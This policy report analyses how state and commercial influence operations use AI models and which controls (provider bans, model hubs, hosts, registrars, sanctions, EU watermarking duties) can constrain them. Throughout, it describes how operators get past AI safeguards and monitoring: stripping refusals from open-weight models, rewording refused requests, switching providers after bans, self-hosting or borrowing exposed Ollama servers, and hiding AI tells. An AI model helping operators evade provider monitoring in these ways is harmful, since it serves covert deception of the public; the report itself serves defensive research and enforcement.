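Detection depends on staff as much as data, because the algorithm's last step is human review. In the hardest Telegram test, reviewers would have had to clear about four innocent channels for every campaign channel they found. A company with a small trust and safety team (the staff who enforce its rules against abuse) can either raise the threshold for flagging accounts and miss quiet campaigns, or remove accounts without checking them properly.

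Detection is harder still for small platforms, which have fewer staff. An operator who spreads accounts over hundreds of sites, as the Chinese police unit said it did, may also leave only two or three on each, so no single site has a cluster to find. Companies could find one by comparing their records, but X has largely abandoned that kind of information sharing.

No outside company monitors who logs in to publish on websites that operators run themselves, such as CopyCop's, so researchers have to connect the sites through shared servers, copied sentences and leaked instructions. A social network can't take the sites down, but it can block links to them and look for the accounts that spread those links.

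## Model hubs, hosting companies and sanctions as points of control

Some points of control besides platforms and text detectors remain when an operator self-hosts a model. The companies that host CopyCop's websites and register their addresses can take them down. An operator also has to get the model from somewhere, buy or rent a machine to run it on, and pay bills. But most of these other companies can only interfere with publishing or payment, and few can stop the operator from generating text.

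### Developers and their licences

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has a licence to enforce and whatever safeguards it trained into the model.

Model licences differ on deceptive political use. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids creating disinformation, generating fake engagement and presenting the model's output as human-written. A website that publishes Llama's text under the names of invented journalists breaks at least the last rule. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks these rules, and that person must then delete the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0. Neither licence restricts how the model is used, so a police unit writing propaganda with R1 wouldn't be in breach.

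There seems to be no public record of a developer ending an influence operator's licence or suing an operator for breaching one. The developer would first have to learn from someone else that the operator was using its model. Licence terms might worry a marketing firm with other clients and a reputation to protect, but a Russian intelligence unit has little reason to follow them.

Safeguards in the weights don't depend on knowing who the user is, but other people can remove them, as the makers of Dolphin and Lexi did. They also may not cover political influence work. The unaltered models in Olejnik's experiment never refused to write a political reply. A developer could train a model to refuse such requests, but many ordinary users also want help arguing about politics.

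### Download hubs

A hub such as Hugging Face can see who uploads a model and how often people download it. It can remove the model or make people apply for access, but it can't see what they do with the file after downloading it.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids intentionally deceptive material, including disinformation. That rule is easier to apply to a collection of fake articles than to an uncensored model, which also has lawful uses. Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022 after its creator used it to post on 4chan, but copies were available elsewhere. No hub appears to have publicly removed a model because an influence operation used it. Removing Dolphin now would inconvenience new users, but existing copies would still work.

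California will regulate model hubs directly from January 1, 2027. Sites that offer model weights to Californians will then be barred from knowingly providing a generative system without the disclosures that state law requires (Mayer Brown, 2025). Those disclosures apply to images, video and audio but not text, according to the National Law Review. The law could therefore affect a model that makes fake videos, but not one that only writes comments.

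### Third-party hosts and server companies

Third-party hosts can monitor their customers and close accounts much as OpenAI does, but none seems to have published case reports on influence operations, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Hosts' bans are also easier to get around, because a banned operator can often find the same open-weight model at another host, whereas an operator who loses access to Claude has to switch to a different model.

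A company that rents out servers doesn't normally see the prompts, but it can switch the machine off. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that cloud providers can disable a server, revoke its credentials or restrict its network access, but that these options often don't exist for home machines and small rented servers. The company also needs a reason to act, which would usually have to come from a researcher, the police or a sanctions list.

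### Domain registrars and web hosts

A registrar sells website addresses and has the buyer's contact and payment details, which may be false. A web host stores a site's files and can see who logs in to change them. Either can take the site offline without knowing which model wrote its articles.

Governments can also seize web domains. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 that belonged to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated Western news sites. But operators can easily replace domains, as CopyCop's did within days of being exposed in May 2024.

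Taking down a whole network at once would set an operator back more than removing its sites one by one. The French advertising agency that used Claude hosted all its fake news sites together, so one hosting company could probably have removed them all. The agency could have uploaded the articles again elsewhere, but if it had also lost the sites' addresses, it would have had to rebuild their links and search rankings.

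### The Treasury's sanctions on CopyCop's sponsor

On December 31, 2024, the US government sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank behind CopyCop, and its director, Valery Korovin. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the US Treasury accused the centre of using generative AI to produce disinformation about the 2024 US election on the GRU's instructions. It also said the centre had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

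According to the Treasury, the GRU gave money to the centre and to a network of helpers in the United States for three purposes:

- building and maintaining a server for the AI tools
- running at least 100 websites
- paying part of the rent on the apartment where the server stood

The Treasury also said the server was built to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block the centre's work. This motive differs from the usual assumption that operators leave ChatGPT to escape bans or refusals, and from Dougan's own complaint about Western bias. If the Treasury is right, pressure from hosting companies had already made the operators change how they worked. But it published no evidence for this motive and didn't name the model on the server.

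The sanctions froze any property the centre and Korovin had in the United States or in the hands of Americans. They also generally bar Americans from giving either of them money, goods or services. American registrars, web hosts and AI companies therefore have a legal duty not to serve them, where otherwise closing an account would have been voluntary. The helpers in the United States face greater legal risk because they are within reach of American courts. The sanctions do not affect a model already stored on the centre's own server.

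CopyCop kept adding websites throughout the following months, so the sanctions didn't disable it, though they may have slowed its growth.

The announcement named the centre and Korovin but not Dougan, so a company that checked a customer called Dougan against those two names would have found no match. Dougan's leaked files suggest that he used Claude, an American service.

### Local models exposed to the internet

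Some self-hosted models are visible from outside because their owners have left them open. In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of a US security company, published a study with Censys, which scans the internet. They looked for open machines running Ollama, the program in Dougan's code. By default Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but changing one setting can open it to everyone.

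Over 293 days, SentinelLABS found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the sightings, while 36% appeared only once. A separate scan, reported in Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed machines. Censys sent each one two test questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one. The SentinelLABS total is larger partly because it includes every machine seen during the 293 days, so it overstates how many were exposed at any one time.

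The study found no influence operations, but at least 201 machines, or about one in 870, ran a model with standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. Their owners could have been propagandists, criminals or hobbyists. The researchers could read only exposed instructions, so the true number is probably higher.

Many of the machines would be hard to shut down. By one classification, 56% were on telecom networks, which include home connections. By another, 32% were on large cloud companies' networks and 32% were on telecom and residential networks. Between 16% and 19% couldn't be classified, which leaves an investigator with no obvious company to contact.

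An operator who keeps Ollama's default setting would never appear in such a scan, so the study can't show how many operators self-host. It mostly finds careless owners. Dougan's public login page suggests that some operators are careless too, but a scan alone wouldn't have connected that page to propaganda.

Operators could also avoid monitoring by sending prompts to a model on a stranger's exposed machine. They wouldn't need an account, and the stranger would pay for the electricity. SentinelLABS named disinformation as one possible use but didn't report a case. The most common models on exposed machines had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is enough to write short political comments.

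The three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, so a few developers' release decisions shape what people run on thousands of machines. Those developers have almost no control over the models once they are released.

### The EU's duty to mark AI text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to systems already on the market by then since December 2, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text on matters of public interest must also tell readers that AI wrote it, unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

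Open-weight models fall into a gap because the duty applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not to models alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission reads the law:

| Who | Duty for AI-written political text |
|---|---|
| A developer that publishes only a model's weights | None under Article 50, though the Commission encourages marking |
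| A company that offers a chatbot built on those weights | Mark the output and provide a way to detect the mark |
| An organisation that builds its own system and aims the articles at EU readers | Mark the output and label the articles, even if it is based outside the EU |
| A private person posting for purely personal reasons | No duty to label |
| A web host or social network that only carries the text | None under Article 50, though the Commission encourages it to keep existing marks |

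On this reading, CopyCop has to mark and label its French articles. It couldn't claim the exception for reviewed text, because that requires a real check of the facts and a publicly identified person or organisation responsible for the publication. Agents that talk to people on social networks have to be designed to disclose that they are AI and whom they act for, so a campaign like IntelEye's would be illegal in the EU if its agents hid this.

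Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, put the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. An advertising agency in France has reason to fear such a fine, but the EU would struggle to collect it from a Moscow think tank. Operators also could not obey the law and remain covert.

A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply. As of November, the signatories of its section on marking included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot (European Commission, 2026). According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the code's first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights. Even if they did, operators could keep using older, unmarked models.

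The code also does not cover most of what bot networks write. Its watermarking measure applies only to text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields, and Musser assumed that a social media post has about 40. CopyCop's articles in the PROPAGIA collection average about 250 tokens, so some of them would also be too short.

Marking could even encourage some operators to self-host. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. This gives operators who publish long articles another reason to use a model that doesn't mark its text.

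### What binds a state unit and what binds a contractor

| Control | State unit with its own machines | Contractor or small group |
|---|---|---|
| Model licence | Little practical effect | May deter a firm with lawful business to protect |
| Removal from a hub | Little effect, since copies already exist | A nuisance for those who need a ready-made model |
| Ban by a third-party host | Irrelevant | Effective until the group finds another host |
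| Shutdown of a rented server | Irrelevant | Effective if someone identifies the server |
| Loss of web addresses or hosting | Effective against sites that use foreign companies | Effective, though often temporary |
| Sanctions | Restrict foreign suppliers and helpers | Can cut off suppliers, banks and clients |
| EU marking duties | Little practical effect | Enforceable against firms with a presence in the EU |

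Platforms and text detectors are nearly the only points of control left when a state unit owns its machines and posts only on social networks. The Chinese police teams may be in this position, if their reports about local models are true. Sanctions could punish the teams' members or suppliers but wouldn't stop the teams from generating text with the model.

CopyCop has state money and its own server, but it also needs websites that pass as French or American newspapers. It could move them all to Russian hosts and domains, but few readers would believe that a site ending in .ru was a local American paper. Registrars and web hosts therefore have leverage over CopyCop that no model developer has.

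Contractors are exposed to almost every control in the table because they rent servers, have bank accounts and want to keep their other customers. A state that hires a contractor to hide its own role also takes on those weaknesses.

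## Whether enforcement by model providers is still worth its cost

OpenAI and Anthropic pay investigators to find influence operators, ban them and write up the cases. Since an operator can now download a good model, a ban may only move the work to a machine that nobody monitors. But investigations produce evidence about a campaign's sponsors and accounts that other companies can use, even if the operator resumes within a week.

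### The "A2Z" operation

The best-documented example of what happens after a ban began in early June 2024, when OpenAI cut off a group that was using its API to write comments for X and Facebook. The operators had used AI for nearly every part of the work. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes them using its models to invent biographies for fake people, analyse other users' posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. Many comments praised Azerbaijan. Others promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest, criticised Donald Trump or supported France's National Rally. OpenAI thought this mixture suggested a commercial operation.

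OpenAI identified around 150 of the operation's accounts. The most popular one it found on X had 222 followers, and most had about 20. Real people occasionally replied, sometimes to disagree.

After the ban, the accounts OpenAI had identified posted nothing during the 2024 election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some resumed in late August, after a break of two to three months. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated but hadn't come from OpenAI's models.

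In April 2025, Anthropic exposed an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a more automated system than the one OpenAI had found. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though nothing went viral. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the posts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests.

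In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the same actor was behind both operations and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the match. It didn't explain what had matched. The public descriptions mention the same platforms, commercial model and interest in the Emirates, but other influence businesses could fit them too. The match therefore depends on records that outsiders can't check.

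The episode supports both sides of the argument. The ban seems to have silenced the known accounts during three elections, a real achievement for one company. But the operator survived, and its later network was about as large and used AI more. It is also unclear whether the ban led the operator to switch to Claude, because Anthropic didn't give a start date and Axios took the match as a sign that the operator had been using both companies' tools.

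OpenAI also shared information with other companies at the time, so the ban may not be the only reason the operators stopped posting. They may have feared that X and Facebook would find them.

### Operators who come back or go elsewhere

Influence operators often carry on after a model refuses their requests or a provider bans them. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and the Bangladeshi operator went through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects that operator to try again.

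Providers can reply that operators forced to switch models lose time and output quality. The loss is probably small for short posts, since Musser estimated that monitoring adds under $250,000 to the cost of producing ten million of them if a good open-weight model is available. The loss is larger for an operator who has built everything around one provider. OpenAI argued that the "A2Z" operators' heavy use of AI made them unusually vulnerable, because one ban disrupted many parts of their work. An operator who divides the work between several tools would lose less from a single ban.

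Providers can also make it harder for operators to switch tools by warning each other. After the Kenyan operator kept returning to ChatGPT, OpenAI told Anthropic, which found the operator's Claude account and banned it. Such warnings block the easiest alternative for someone who wants a leading commercial model, but they don't prevent a move to DeepSeek or a model on a private machine.

### What operators learn from being exposed

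A public report can show operators which mistakes gave them away. The Russian "Stop News" operation's use of AI-generated images "has fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta exposed it in 2024, according to the French agency VIGINUM, which OpenAI quoted. OpenAI saw the same change when the operators returned to ChatGPT. A scam network also removed em dashes from its text, although it probably got the idea from general discussion online. Anthropic lists better concealment among the main trends in its recent cases.

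But "Stop News" had relied unusually heavily on images, so giving them up may have weakened it. Some operators also remain careless after being exposed. STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in 2024, was back the next year. OpenAI (2025) published a Spanish post about Gaza from one of the operation's accounts, which usually wrote in English about Scotland and had apparently switched by mistake.

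Such examples can't show how many operators learned, because the ones who hid successfully aren't in the reports. Providers can reduce the risk by publishing what a campaign did without explaining how they detected it.

### Monitoring ordinary users

Influence operators are so rare among a provider's customers that even an accurate detection system flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has ten million customers, of whom 1,000 are influence operators. If its software flags 90% of the operators and 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 900 operators and about 10,000 innocent customers. Staff reviewing every flagged account would read the chats of about 11 innocent customers for each operator.

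Automated screening reduces how much staff read, but the software still processes private conversations for a purpose their authors didn't choose.

Privacy groups seem to have written little about this kind of monitoring. Human Rights Watch has objected that X's location labels could endanger critics of governments abroad, and that objection would apply at least as strongly to stored chats.

If model providers stopped looking for influence operators, their customers wouldn't gain much privacy. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered influence operations and six other kinds of misuse, including hacking, fraud and weapons development, and the company would still need to monitor customers for those six. Looking for influence operators adds to the loss of privacy mainly because the chats are political, so a mistaken flag may lead staff to read an ordinary activist's plans.

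### Campaigns that few people saw

If hardly anyone reads a campaign's posts, preventing them achieves little. Of the operations OpenAI disrupted in roughly the first nine months of 2024, four produced some election content, and all four stayed in the second-lowest category of the Breakout Scale. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that the deception with the widest social media reach among its case studies was a hoax about the use of AI.

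Enforcement may explain part of these campaigns' low reach. In 2024 OpenAI stopped an Israeli company's comments about India's election less than 24 hours after they began. Nobody can know whether those comments would have found an audience, though most such campaigns don't.

Some campaigns can also do harm without reaching many people. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist, then used it to impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him. The operators also used archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic placed the operation in Category 2, but a few leaked conversations could put those people in danger.

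Another operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The testimony was meant for diplomats, so social media engagement would be a poor measure of its success.

A ban may also be least effective against the campaigns with the largest audiences. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic broadcast its material every day on a local radio station and reached Category 4. Anthropic could stop the operator from using its model to write, but the station could keep broadcasting.

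### Evidence from operators' paperwork

The strongest argument for enforcement is that operators tell chatbots things they would never publish. "Dark Clark" identified its own front organisation this way. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the Chinese police user's status report on the Takaichi campaign and found an X account that had posted it five times on November 19, 2025. The account's only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by the dissident "Teacher Li", including insults against him and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. OpenAI could therefore connect two campaigns with different targets, ten months apart.

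An outside researcher could have found both sets of posts but would have had little reason to look for that hashtag. Providers keep this advantage only as long as operators use monitored models for their paperwork. A local model can edit a status report well enough, so a cautious manager could end the advantage by telling staff to use one.

### Whether platforms act on providers' leads

A provider's lead is most valuable if a social network uses it to remove accounts. The clearest public example of information passing between companies concerns STORM-2035:

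1. In August 2024, Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to the operation.
2. OpenAI used Microsoft's report to find related ChatGPT accounts, and banned them.
3. OpenAI discovered that the same operators were also writing for accounts on X and Instagram, and told other companies.
4. Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to an Iranian campaign from 2021 that had targeted people in Scotland.

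Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before, but OpenAI's account of the case doesn't show that its information caused Meta to remove anything. Meta later removed another Iranian network, aimed at Azeri speakers, and linked it to STORM-2035, but The Record's report on that removal doesn't mention a tip from OpenAI.

The same problem affects other joint cases. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta both acted against Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. KQED, a US public broadcaster, reported that Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, but did not say which company had found the operation first.

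In other cases, the provider's information made no visible difference. X suspended accounts connected to the Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign independently of OpenAI's assessment. According to OpenAI, the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found some of the "Nine-emdash Line" accounts that were still posting on X after OpenAI's ban.

There is good public evidence that the tips AI companies receive help them ban operators, but little that the tips they send lead social networks to remove accounts. This may be partly because companies don't always say where a lead came from. Anthropic has shared useful material, including an identifier for the French advertising agency's network of fake news sites, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone acted on it.

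Even a successful account removal may have only a temporary effect. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buys fake engagement each year to test whether social networks catch it. In its sixth test, it found that fake engagement was still widely available. An operator who loses accounts can therefore buy some replacement activity, although the test used non-political posts and platforms may watch political ones more closely.

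### What public attribution adds

Publishing a case lets people outside the company correct it. OpenAI originally placed "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the operation's rating to Category 2.

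Publication also warns people whose names an operation has used without their knowledge. The International Burke Institute listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and Brandt reported that none of them had heard of it. An editor who receives an article from the institute can now look up the institute's history.

Commercial operators have more to lose from public exposure than intelligence services do. The Istanbul company that Anthropic connected to election manipulation in Malaysia had also sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. If the company applies again, the regulator can read Anthropic's report before deciding.

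### An illustrative model

A hypothetical example shows how displacement affects the value of enforcement. Suppose 100 campaigns of equal size are running, and 60 of them use monitored models. Providers find and ban 30% of the 60, or 18 campaigns. If the operators replace 80% of the lost output using other tools, the bans prevent only the remaining 20%, which equals the output of 3.6 campaigns. However, all 18 investigations can still produce leads.

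| Campaigns using monitored models | Campaigns found | Output prevented if operators replace 80% | Output prevented if operators replace 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 3.6 campaigns | 9 campaigns |
| 40 | 12 | 2.4 campaigns | 6 campaigns |
| 20 | 6 | 1.2 campaigns | 3 campaigns |
| 10 | 3 | 0.6 campaigns | 1.5 campaigns |

If the number of monitored campaigns falls from 60 to 20 while the provider's budget and detection rate stay the same, each lead costs three times as much. With fewer campaigns to look for, the same staff might find a larger share of them, which would partly offset the increase. If they found 60% of the 20, they would still produce 12 leads.

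The leads can easily be worth more than the lost output. With 80% replacement, they are worth more if social networks use them to shut down more than one in five of the 18 campaigns, or at least four. That assumes those campaigns don't rebuild their accounts, so the true threshold is probably higher.

The result changes again if some operators use several tools. Suppose 20 of the 60 campaigns use a monitored model only for internal reports and write their posts elsewhere. Providers would still find 18 campaigns, but about six of those would lose no public output. The amount of output prevented would fall to the equivalent of 2.4 campaigns, while the number of leads would stay the same. The leads might improve, since internal reports contain more information about sponsors and plans than tweets do.

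Stricter enforcement could also drive operators away. If doubling the detection rate to 60% made half of the 60 campaigns leave, providers would find 18 of the remaining 30, as many as before. The 30 that left would be using tools they had liked less, but investigators would no longer see their prompts. This calculation leaves out campaigns that never start because their organisers fear exposure, and it counts a campaign with 20 readers the same as one with a radio station.

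### Banning or watching

A provider that finds an operator has several options, and can combine most of them.

| Policy | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Works immediately and needs no investigation | The operator can reword the request or use another model |
| Ban at once | Stops all of the operator's work on that account | The provider stops learning about the campaign |
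| Watch, then ban | May reveal colleagues, accounts and sponsors | The provider keeps helping the campaign in the meantime |
| Publish the case | Outsiders can check it, and potential clients and victims learn of it | Operators learn from their mistakes |
| Share data privately | Platforms can act before the operator reacts | The public can't check the accusation, and the recipient may ignore it |

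The Takaichi case shows that banning an account quickly can deprive a provider of evidence. If OpenAI had closed the account as soon as ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, the company wouldn't have received the later status report with the hashtag. It is unclear whether OpenAI was deliberately watching the user or hadn't noticed the account yet.

Waiting and watching is much harder to defend when the model's output goes straight to the people being deceived than when an operator uses the model for paperwork. A provider can't spend a month investigating comments that are published the day before an election. While the MEK-linked operators were impersonating the activist, each extra day of access could have exposed more of his contacts.

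As a compromise, a provider could refuse the most harmful requests while it continues to investigate. The refusals may warn the operator, and the investigation raises a privacy problem because staff would be reading one customer's chats for weeks based on a suspicion. A time limit and a second reviewer would help. OpenAI and Anthropic don't routinely publish how long they watch an account before closing it, so outsiders can't judge how they make this choice.

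Sharing findings privately and then publishing them works better than doing only one. A provider can warn the social networks first, give them a few days to find the rest of the accounts, and then publish. In the "A2Z" case, OpenAI eventually made the match by recognising the operator from Anthropic's published report.

### What different groups want from enforcement

Investigators at model providers make fairly modest claims for their work. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that AI companies' insights can strengthen other defences but "cannot replace them". The company has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and it decides which cases to publish.

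Independent researchers mostly want more of this reporting, although they disagree about how much the campaigns matter. Brandt calls for routine reporting, and DiResta doubts how persuasive the campaigns are. These views are compatible because reports of failed campaigns are also useful evidence.

Privacy advocates and supporters of open models have overlapping concerns. Like influence operators, lawyers and dissidents may want a local model because no company can read their prompts. Supporters of open models can accept that providers should ban operators and still reject restrictions on downloads, which would affect everyone who uses the model rather than one customer. They can also point to the campaigns' low reach as evidence that most operators aren't limited by access to a model. The best reply is that open models deprive providers of evidence about operators as well as removing restrictions,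 and the evidence seems to be worth more than preventing the posts.

### Missing evidence of deterrence

Nobody has shown that provider enforcement deters influence operations, partly because providers can't tell operators who gave up from those who switched to running a model on a private machine. The "A2Z" accounts' silence is the closest thing to a measurement, but it is a single case with no comparison group.

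Researchers could measure the effect of bans better if providers and social networks pooled their data. They could count the posts from each campaign's known accounts in the six months before and after a ban, then compare the change with that in similar campaigns that social networks had found but no provider had banned. They would have to exclude accounts that the social networks removed. Leaked files could also help, since an operator who loses access to a model may complain to a manager or ask for money to replace it.

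Such a study would measure how many posts a ban prevents, but not how much harm it prevents. The newsletter Asimov's Addendum (2025) noted in its *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* that there is little serious research on how AI persuasion affects people after companies release their models. Without that research, nobody can work out how many people the prevented posts would have persuaded.
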